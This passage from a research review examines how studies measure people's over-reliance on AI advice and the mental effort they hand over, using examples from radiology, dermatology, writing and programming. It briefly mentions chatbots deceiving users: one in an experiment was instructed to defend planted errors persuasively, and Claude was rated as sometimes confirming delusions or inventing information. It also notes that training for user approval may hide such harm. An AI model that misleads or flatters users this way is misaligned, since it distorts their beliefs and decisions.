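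Fischer and Schraffenberger's emphasis on the whole process of deciding is useful because a person can think carefully and still agree with the AI. But many of their items are worded to measure the software's help rather than the user's own thinking. They considered both "The DSS helped me to evaluate the recommendation" and "I evaluated the machine recommendation", and chose to focus on the first kind. A radiologist who carefully checked a suggestion against the image without any help from the software would have to disagree with the first statement. Researchers need the second kind to find out whether users have stopped thinking.

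Confidence is another difficult dimension, since an overconfident person may see no need to examine the evidence. Fischer and Schraffenberger acknowledge this and suggest balancing items about confidence with others about reflection and alternatives. So far they have only collected possible items, which is the first stage of developing a scale. Someone still has to choose the final items and test whether people with high scores examine the evidence more closely.

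Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned students to write an argument with or without ChatGPT, then used an engagement scale to measure their mental effort, attention, deep processing and strategic thinking. The ChatGPT group scored significantly lower. But the scale counts mental effort as part of engagement, so a tool that only saved effort would also lower the score. Separate results for effort and deep processing would be more informative than the total.

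### What knowledge workers report

The largest of these studies, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 319 people, recruited online, who use generative AI at work at least once a week. They gave examples of using it in their own jobs, and the study analysed 936 of these examples. For each one, participants rated how AI had changed the effort of six kinds of thinking, on a five-point scale from "much less effort" to "much more effort". The table gives the results, and its last column is calculated from the published counts.

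| Kind of thinking | Less or much less effort | More or much more effort |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling information | 72% | 4% |
| Organising and understanding it | 79% | 5% |
| Applying it to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Analysing | 72% | 4% |
| Combining ideas | 76% | 5% |
| Evaluating | 55% | 16% |

Evaluation had the fewest reports of less effort and about three times as many reports of more effort as any other activity. This fits participants' comments that AI had shifted their work from finding information to verifying it. One lawyer said he had to spend time checking ChatGPT's answers because it tended to invent information to support whatever point he was making. A programmer found that adapting AI-written code to fit his own took more effort than writing it himself.

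Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to say so when they were confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, halved the odds of reporting critical thinking. For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point would reduce that chance to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds.

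Lee and colleagues give four possible reasons why people reported less effort. People may have done the same thinking with better support, handed some of it to the AI, done less thinking overall, or confused the effort of thinking critically with the effort of the whole task. The researchers saw signs of this confusion in the answers, especially when people were satisfied with the AI's output. We therefore can't infer from the percentages how much critical thinking was lost.

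The survey also can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less, because people may be more confident in AI on routine tasks that need little critical thought. Lee and colleagues say the tools encourage over-reliance, but they did not check whether the AI's output was correct, so they couldn't count how often people followed wrong advice. Participants also had to compare each task with how it would have felt without AI, which is hard to judge from memory.

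### The EEG study of essay writing

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, tried to measure the effect of AI on thinking more directly. In a four-month study, they divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person completed three sessions in the same group while wearing EEG electrodes. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

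The main EEG measure was connectivity, a statistical estimate of how strongly activity at one electrode influences activity at another. Kosmyna and colleagues reported the strongest connectivity in people who wrote without tools and the weakest in ChatGPT users. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When they later wrote without help, their connectivity was still reduced in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement. The researchers warned of "cognitive debt", a lasting harm from handing mental work to AI.

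In a comment on that study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence doesn't support such strong conclusions. They calculate that a study of this kind would need about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is a demanding standard, since many researchers aim for 80%, but the fourth session, which is the main evidence for lasting harm, had only 18 participants. Those participants also wrote on topics they had already seen, so practice may have affected the results.

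The EEG analysis has more serious problems. The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests and didn't explain clearly how they had corrected for false positives. They also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another. This count doesn't measure the overall strength of brain activity, because a group could have slightly stronger activity in many connections and much weaker activity in a few. The pattern was also less consistent than the summary suggested. In the beta band, Stanković and colleagues found that more of the significant connections favoured the ChatGPT group than the group without tools.

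Even a reliable difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret. Stanković and colleagues point out that it could reflect attention, strategy or motivation. Writing an essay and supervising software that writes one are also different tasks, so we would expect different brain activity even if people did both carefully.

ChatGPT users' difficulty with quoting is easier to understand, because people are likely to remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they accepted. It shows that these users remembered the wording less well, but not that they understood the argument less well. Stanković and colleagues add that search-engine users quoted about as well as people without tools, and see this as evidence against the idea that more help always brings more cognitive debt. But with only 18 people in each group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a small one.

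### Measuring load and reliance in the same task

Researchers have to measure cognitive load and over-reliance in the same people to find out whether low load accompanies over-reliance. Rejc did this in two laboratory studies where people followed instructions for an experimental juice mixer through an augmented-reality display. In the first study, all 36 participants had a manual, and 18 of them also had an AI assistant that was always right. Both groups completed several tasks and filled in the raw NASA-TLX. Reported workload fell as they progressed, and people who reported more of it tended to trust the AI less, particularly in the group that used the assistant.

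In the second study, 18 other people used an assistant that made mistakes in the first task, where about 81% of its guidance was correct. Rejc recorded how often they followed wrong instructions and how long they looked at the manual and the chat window. People who trusted the AI more followed more of its mistakes, performed worse and, according to the eye-tracking data, checked less.

The eye-tracking data help to interpret a low workload score. Someone who reports little effort probably isn't checking if they seldom look at the manual, but may simply find the task easy if they consult it regularly. Gaze is imperfect evidence, because a person can look at a page without thinking about it. The workload score covers a whole task, so it can't show how much effort someone made at the moment they followed a wrong instruction. The study had only 18 participants, too few to estimate precisely how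 load and over-reliance are related.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also combines the two, comparing people's writing with AI text and then giving them a workload questionnaire. The questionnaire was a minor part of the experiment, intended mainly to help participants reflect on the task. The paper also describes earlier research in which people preferred automated help because it felt easier, even though it offered less cognitive benefit. A designer aiming only for low effort would have chosen the automated help.

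### Do the measures agree?

Ratings from the same questionnaire can agree well even if people give them at different times. In two simulation studies, NASA found a high correlation between workload ratings given during the task and ratings given later while watching a replay. This is reassuring for researchers who can't interrupt a radiologist's work, although a replay gives people more information than memory alone.

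Different measures agree much less well. Babaei and colleagues describe research by Matthews and others in which several load measures each responded to changes in a task and seemed reliable, but did not agree with each other. Babaei and colleagues also ran their own experiment comparing NASA-TLX with the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which asks about 17 specific processes such as short-term memory and recognising words. They found little evidence that the two measured the same thing, or that either was sensitive to the differences that interface researchers care about. Both are questionnaires, so the disagreement can't be explained by differences between self-report and physiological measures.

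One possible explanation is that mental workload has several parts and each measure detects some of them. Another is that there is no single underlying quantity, and "workload" is a convenient name for whatever a particular scale measures. Researchers haven't settled the question, and one review that Babaei and colleagues cite found 68 definitions of the term. On either explanation, pupil dilation can't confirm or refute a NASA-TLX score the way a second thermometer can check the first.

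Some researchers recommend combining questionnaires, performance measures and physiological signals. Together these measure burden more completely, but they also let a researcher choose whichever result supports the tool. In a hospital, radiologists' own ratings are the most relevant evidence of whether they find the work tiring. To find out whether they still examine the images, the hospital needs to record where they look and test whether they notice when the AI is wrong.

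## What can be measured when the AI converses or drafts?

Agreement and switch rates work when an AI gives one answer and the user accepts or rejects it, but a conversation with a chatbot rarely contains a single piece of advice to compare with the final decision. For example, a radiologist might ask a chatbot about an uncertain mammogram. The chatbot lists reasons for a biopsy and for waiting, then revises its view when the radiologist mentions the patient's family history. The radiologist then orders a biopsy for a reason that came up in the third reply.

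In a September 2025 paper on over-reliance, since revised, Ibrahim and colleagues explain why the usual scores fail for language models. A conversation has no clear decision point, and an early reply can shape how users see the problem before they have formed an opinion. The output is often partly right, so a user may accept one claim in a paragraph and reject the next. Many requests, such as those for career advice, have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't say what the user should have rejected. It can also be unclear what counts as reliance, for example when a chatbot's argument for option A convinces someone who then chooses option B.

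### What to measure instead

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring reliance at more than one point, judging it by its outcome, and recording how people check the AI's output.

A researcher can measure reliance at several points by counting the changes needed to turn the AI's draft into the final text (the edit distance), comparing the meaning of the two texts sentence by sentence, or tracking how much AI material the user adopts in each turn of a conversation. Tracking each turn might show that people who accept a chatbot's first outline reject very little afterwards.

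Judging reliance by outcome requires knowing whether users achieved their goal, which may take weeks to find out if they wanted advice. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest defining over-reliance as relying on the AI and not getting the desired outcome, and under-reliance as failing without relying on it when only relying on it would have worked. Only the second definition considers what would have happened otherwise. Under the first, a person who follows sensible advice about a job interview and doesn't get the job would count as over-reliant, even if no advice could have helped. The simpler scores have the same hindsight problem, but it may be worse here because so much besides the advice affects the outcome.

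To study checking, researchers can measure whether people open the AI's sources, ask follow-up questions or feel confident in their final answer. In a controlled study, they can also plant errors in the output and compare how often people rely on it with how often it is correct.

### How much of a draft did the user keep?

Suppose a chatbot drafts a letter to a patient, and the radiologist edits it before sending it.

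| Chatbot's draft | Letter sent | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Thank you for coming to your recent breast screening appointment. | Unchanged | 0 |
| Your mammogram shows a small area that is probably harmless. | Unchanged | 0 |
| We recommend that you have another mammogram in twelve months. | We recommend that you have another mammogram in six months. | 1 |
| There is no need to contact your doctor before then. | Please call us at once if you notice any lump. | 10 |
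| We have also sent this letter to your own doctor. | Unchanged | 0 |

Each sentence has ten words. The radiologist kept three of the five sentences, or 60%, but 39 of the 50 words in the final letter came from the chatbot, or 78%. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) defines AI reliance as this second figure, counted in characters instead of words. The edit distance is 11 words, and dividing by the length of the text gives a score between 0 and 1:

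Normalised edit distance = words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer text = 11 ÷ 50 = 0.22

*NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset on how students write essays with ChatGPT, includes a similar measure:

Human contribution ratio = user's words that remain ÷ (user's words that remain + AI's words that remain) = 11 ÷ (11 + 39) = 0.22

Edit distance can differ greatly depending on which draft is compared with the final text, so a researcher has to decide which draft to start from. Suppose a student writes a 500-word essay, asks ChatGPT to proofread it, and replaces the original with the corrected version. The edit distance between ChatGPT's version and the final essay is zero, and so is the human contribution ratio, although the student did nearly all the work. The edit distance between the student's original and the final essay might be 0.05.

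None of these scores reflects how much a change matters. The most important edit in the letter may be changing "twelve months" to "six", which adds only 0.02 to the edit distance. If that was the chatbot's only mistake, a radiologist who corrected it and changed nothing else would have relied on the draft appropriately, even though 98% of the words came from AI. Another radiologist could rewrite every sentence in a friendlier style but leave in "twelve months", and would then appear to have relied on the draft very little.

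Some overlap with AI text is also coincidence. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, 47 people wrote about the same short story, some with an AI suggestion and some without. The researchers compared every answer with the AI's text, including answers from people who had never seen it, to get a baseline for how similar two texts on the same story would be anyway. People who saw a fully written AI answer wrote text closer to it in wording and sentiment. The suggestions contained no errors, so this shows that the AI influenced people's writing but not that they over-relied on it.

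Writers often keep nearly everything an AI adds. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, re-analysed keystroke records from 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with GPT-3, an early language model. About 93% of the characters GPT-3 inserted remained in the final text, a slightly higher share than for characters the writers typed themselves. In another dataset, programmers left only 14% of the code suggestions they accepted unchanged. One explanation is that programmers can find faults by running the code, while writers have no such test. But the writers had picked each short suggestion themselves and typically paused for almost three seconds after accepting it, so they may have kept the text because they wanted it. The two figures also measure different things. After a one-word edit, most of a prose suggestion's characters still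 count as kept, but a code suggestion no longer counts as unchanged.

The share of AI text isn't a good guide to autonomy. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), about 28–30% of the text in people's final drafts came from AI. Suggestions in the writer's own style raised that share by about five percentage points, and writers felt more ownership of the text. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), a different kind of personalised assistant raised the average reliance score from 0.71 to 0.92, but people felt less autonomy and less ownership.

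More editing doesn't necessarily produce better writing. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their drafts after feedback from chatbots that flattered them to different degrees. Edit distance averaged 0.27 with an objective chatbot and 0.19 with a mildly flattering one, but the variation across the chatbots could be due to chance. The final texts did not differ detectably in quality.

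### Did the user check?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, avoided the lack of a right answer by planting errors in a chatbot's replies. A summary or a travel plan has no single correct version, but a false fact in it is still false. They asked 77 people to summarise a scientific article, plan a trip to Copenhagen and rank items by their usefulness for survival. The chatbot introduced 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip, such as wrong admission prices. For these two tasks:

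Over-reliance = planted errors in the final text ÷ all planted errors

Someone whose summary contains four of the 11 errors scores 36%. This score is more informative than edit distance because it shows whether wrong information ended up in the summary. But a person who writes a very short summary will leave out most of the errors without noticing them, so a low score doesn't prove that they checked.

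Liu and colleagues also recorded people's clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, and used software to look for patterns. In the travel task, people with high over-reliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low over-reliance did so one to three times a minute. They tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot, and sometimes edited what they had pasted. These patterns could help detect over-reliance in texts where nobody has planted errors, but they are only correlations. Liu and colleagues labelled each recorded minute with the person's score for the whole task, so the data can't show whether someone was accepting an error at that moment.

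Users can ask follow-up questions and still over-rely on a chatbot, so treating these questions as a sign of checking can be misleading. In the ranking task, some people with high over-reliance hesitated and questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer. Liu and colleagues had instructed it to defend its errors with convincing reasons. These people tried to check the answer, but they asked the same chatbot that had misled them.

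### The offloading score

Two programmers can finish with identical code even if one designed it and the other accepted whatever an AI produced. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by estimating, in four steps, how much work each person handed over.

1. Software records the user's clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, and language models turn these into a list of steps, such as writing code or testing a button.
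2. A language model identifies the steps in which the user had help from AI.
3. For each of these, the model writes out the steps an average person would have taken to get the same result without AI.
4. The researcher puts these into the list in place of the AI-assisted steps and compares the lengths of the two lists:

Offloading score = (steps without AI − actual steps) ÷ steps without AI

One developer in their study accepted a set of AI changes that made a web page fit a phone screen. The model replaced that single step with nine, including editing three parts of the layout, viewing the page at phone size and running tests. If the developer had taken ten steps in total and done the other nine unaided, the version without AI would have 18 steps, and the score would be (18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 0.44.

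This example also shows how much the score depends on the model's guess. The nine steps include running automatic checks and saving the changes with a description. The developer might have skipped these, or done them later anyway, in which case they would count twice. The score also gives every step equal weight, so opening a file counts as much as working out a design.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance developers, who each built a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Half had a limit of one hour and half had four. Earlier research found that people rely on tools more under time pressure, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the time limit had no effect.

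| Measure | One hour | Four hours | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| AI-assisted steps as a share of all steps | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of the code that came from AI | 15.2% | 5.2% | 0.072 |
| Self-reported mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score is more sensitive than existing measures, but the evidence for this is thin. The AI's share of the code was almost three times as high in the one-hour group, and with 20 people in each group, the difference between *p*-values of 0.018 and 0.072 doesn't establish that one measure is better. Mental demand was a poor comparison, because a tight deadline can increase it while AI reduces it. The biggest problem is that the share of steps that involved AI (second row of the table) also separated the groups, without any guesses about what people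 would have done otherwise. The researchers report this share but don't include it among the measures they compare with their own. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the score's new element, the imagined steps, adds much.

The imagined steps are fairly plausible. Twenty of the developers each rated five imagined steps from their own work, and scored more than 85% of them at least 3 out of 5. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only a little over 60% of the steps scored 4 or 5.

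It's also unclear when a high score is bad. The developers answered ten questions about how their own application worked, and those with higher offloading scores understood it slightly less well (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out about 30% of participants, who had fairly high scores and good understanding, but removing the people who least fit a pattern always makes it look stronger. Several of the excluded participants said they had used AI for features they couldn't build themselves, so they may have been learning from it. Nobody has yet shown that the score works outside programming or that it predicts a later loss of skill.

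### Rating conversations for their effect on autonomy

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which employs two of the four researchers. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Suppose someone who values a local forest but is short of time asks a chatbot to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If they submit a comment that doesn't reflect their position, their action conflicts with their values, even though their beliefs are accurate and their values are their own.

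A transcript rarely shows a person's real values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table shows how they defined the severe level and how often it occurred. The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe level | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms delusions or gives invented information | About 1 in 1,300 |
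| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude, in several areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models did the rating. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations where distortion was unlikely, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, then rated these for each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, such as the user being emotionally attached to Claude or in a crisis. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

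To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is easy to reach on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The initial filter wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations in which the potential or a risk condition was rated moderate or severe.

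Small classification errors can greatly distort the count of rare cases. Conversations with moderate potential to distort actions were about 50 times as common as severe ones. If Opus had mistaken just 2% of the moderate cases for severe, that would account for every severe case it found. Fifty labelled conversations are far too few to rule this out. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise, and the figures are best read as evidence that severe cases occur but are rare.

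An interaction can also have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the power doctors have over patients, because doctors control access to medicines and know more about the illness. Whether this power harms patients depends on how doctors use it. Similarly, a person might ask Claude to settle a moral question, agree with the answer after thinking it over, and come to no harm.

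The study looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users saying they had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent Claude-written messages to partners or relatives, and many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since most people who regret following advice won't return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but they checked the ratings for actual harm on only a handful of examples, so some cases could be false alarms.

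In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had above-average approval. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average where they seemed to have acted against their values. The low approval in the second group is not surprising, because regret was one of the signs used to identify it. People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Still, the result suggests that satisfaction scores are a poor way to detect a loss of autonomy. A company that trains its chatbot to earn approval could make the problem worse without noticing it in the ratings.

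### Testing the chatbot instead of the user

Testing how a chatbot behaves is much easier than finding out what happens to its users. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) wrote *HumanAgencyBench*, a test of six behaviours that they think support people's agency, which they define as the capacity to shape one's own future by acting. The behaviours are asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and declining to act as a partner or professional adviser.

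A language model generated 500 messages from imaginary users for each behaviour, or 3,000 in total. Another model scored the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. In one test, a statistics student wants help understanding a result but asks not to be given the answer. A reply that gives the answer loses seven points. The researchers tested 25 models, whose average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting values. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting values. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

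To check the scoring, 468 people judged 900 of the replies. The scoring model agreed moderately with their average judgement (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual people's judgements agreed less with the average of the others (0.32). This low agreement suggests that people have different ideas about what supports agency. For example, an experienced user who asks a vague question may want a quick answer based on reasonable assumptions, but a model scores higher on the test if it asks what the user meant.

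Each test also consists of one message and one reply, with no real person involved. A chatbot with a high score tends to leave decisions to users, but some users may ask again until it decides for them, or take the same question to another chatbot. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials to find out whether the chatbots' behaviours help people, for example by giving some students an assistant that encourages learning and others one that doesn't.

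## How often do people follow wrong AI advice in experiments?

Published rates of following wrong AI advice range from 7% to more than 50%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between people and tasks, since a specialist will catch errors that a student misses. But much of it comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they divided by.

### How far accuracy falls

Some of the largest losses in accuracy occurred in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists saw wrong suggestions on 12 of the 40 test images. The table shows how often they chose the right category. The last column combines the other two to cover all 40 images.

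| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Copying every suggestion would have given the right answer on 70% of the images, but the two less experienced groups scored lower. They were rarely right when the suggestion was wrong, and they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for further tests.

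Inexperienced radiologists were right on only 19.8% of the images with wrong suggestions, but they may have followed fewer than 80% of those suggestions, because they could reject one and still pick another wrong category. The comparison is also between different images, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with.

A randomised trial can rule out that explanation by giving two groups the same cases with different advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six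 recommendations.

Three assessors scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps without knowing which group a physician was in. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

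These averages cover all six cases, including three with sound advice, so they understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. If the errors did no harm in those three cases, the adjusted loss in the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the errors.

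The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after a course of this length. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. No group worked without ChatGPT, so we also don't know whether physicians given the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have with no AI.

### Mistakes people would have made anyway

A person who gives the same wrong answer as an AI might have given it anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), the AI generated a diagnosis during every consultation, but only some of the physicians could see it. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was visible, compared with 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden.

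Physicians in the second group never saw the AI's advice, so they can't have followed it. The same cases presumably misled both them and the AI. Seeing the AI's suggestion may have caused the difference of about 16 points, but it could also be due to chance. The estimated effect of seeing the suggestion was a doubling of the odds of a matching error, with uncertainty ranging from slightly lower odds to five times higher.

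In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, with 15 years of experience on average, to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. For each lesion, the dermatologists first answered without help by setting a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant). They then saw a simulated AI's answer on the same scale and could move their slider. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and they made it give wrong answers on five lesions chosen at random.

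The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 67% to 70% after they saw correct AI advice and fell from 51% to 44% after they saw wrong advice. The final answers alone show a gap of about 26 points between right and wrong advice. But 16 points of that gap existed before the dermatologists saw any advice, even though the researchers had ignored difficulty when choosing which lesions the AI would get wrong. Some of the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists could also have existed before they saw advice, though it is unlikely that all of it did.

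### One set of decisions, four rates

Küper and colleagues published the number of cases for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so readers can calculate several rates from the same 5,352 decisions.

| What counts as following wrong advice | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong final answer, out of all cases with wrong advice | 625 ÷ 1,115 | 56% |
| Giving up a right answer, out of cases where only the dermatologist was right at first | 82 ÷ 569 | 14% |
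| Giving up a right answer, out of all initial disagreements | 82 ÷ 1,953 | 4% |
| Giving up a right answer, out of all decisions | 82 ÷ 5,352 | 1.5% |

In 543 of the 625 cases that make up the 56%, the dermatologist had already been wrong before seeing the advice, so the 14% best isolates the AI's influence. It corresponds to the relative self-reliance (RSR) of 85.6% that Küper and colleagues report.

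The choice of rate can reverse a comparison between studies. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation written by a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and participants accepted them in 374 of 748 instances (50%). Measured in the same way, the dermatologists' rate is 56%, so they would appear to have over-relied more than the nurses and physicians, even though they hardly ever changed their minds.

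*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a rate at the other end of the range, 7%, among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 decisions, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

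The 7% is a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Calculated the same way, the figure for the dermatologists is 1.5%. Rosbach and colleagues note that their rate is consistent with an older review by Goddard and colleagues, in which clinicians gave up right answers in 6% to 11% of consultations. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A person who estimates 24% one day could easily say 26% two weeks later. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without AI, which would have shown how often this happens.

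The published rates look like this side by side:

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Wrong readings, out of all readings with a wrong suggestion | 55–80% |
| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* | 36% | Diagnoses matching a wrong suggestion, out of consultations with one on display | 57% |
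| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | Wrong recommendations accepted, out of all wrong ones | 50% |
| Küper and colleagues | 21% | Right answers given up, out of cases where only the person was right at first | 14% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | About half had sizeable errors | Right judgements given up, out of all decisions | 7% |

The three high rates include mistakes that people might have made without the AI, while the two low rates exclude anyone who started with a wrong answer. Differences in denominator therefore account for much of the spread, but calculating exactly how much would require the full records from each study.

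### Could people have spotted the errors?

Studies also differ in whether participants could notice that the advice was wrong. Küper and colleagues chose the AI's errors and its apparent confidence at random, so the advice itself contained no sign of an error. The dermatologists could rely only on their own reading of the lesion.

The nurses and physicians had more help. A physician had checked that each wrong recommendation was wrong for the patient described, so a careful reader with enough medical knowledge could find the conflict. They accepted 84% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, distinguishing between them much more clearly than people did in most of the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-analysed. Although the tool was wrong more often than right, they made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% for someone who accepted every recommendation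 and 52% for someone who rejected every one. The 50% acceptance rate for wrong advice does not show this overall performance.

The 50% figure is somewhat uncertain. Choudhury and colleagues treated 50 missing responses as rejections, and if all of them concerned wrong recommendations, the true rate was closer to 54%. Participants came from a paid online panel and reported their own professions, and nobody checked their licences. Nurses also don't usually diagnose alone, and the researchers say they weren't testing whether participants could.

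Participants also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Choudhury and colleagues infer that lower trust doesn't necessarily lead people to reject advice. That may be true, but the averages don't establish it. Participants could have fully trusted the wrong recommendations they accepted and strongly distrusted those they rejected, which would also lower the average. The trust score is also poorly suited to separating trust from acceptance, because one of its three questions asked how likely people were to act on the recommendation.

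Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system whose errors came from applying it to images unlike its training data. The screen marked the cells the system had detected, so a pathologist could see if it had mistaken healthy cells for tumour. Experts may learn to recognise such errors, unlike the random ones the dermatologists faced.

### Learning from results

An AI's mistakes should become easier to recognise once people see how its advice turns out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they were physicians. (The total happens to be 223, the same as the number of dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' unrelated study.)

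Each participant treated 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since both groups responded to the drug in the same way. At the end, participants rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

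| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
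| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the false label led physicians to give the drug to about ten fewer of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients. Going without the drug lowered each of those patients' chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, which amounts to about five fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, physicians believed that an ineffective drug worked, especially for the patients the AI had recommended.

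This may be partly because the labels influenced what the physicians could learn. To find out that a drug is useless, a doctor has to see how patients fare without it, and these doctors left few of the "high sensitivity" patients untreated. Physicians who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients also rated it as more effective for them. Some participants may also have misunderstood the rating. The averages of 69.5 and 67.6 are close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, so people may have reported that figure without subtracting the recovery rate among untreated patients. This could explain why they overrated the useless drug, but not why their ratings differed between two groups with the same recovery rates.

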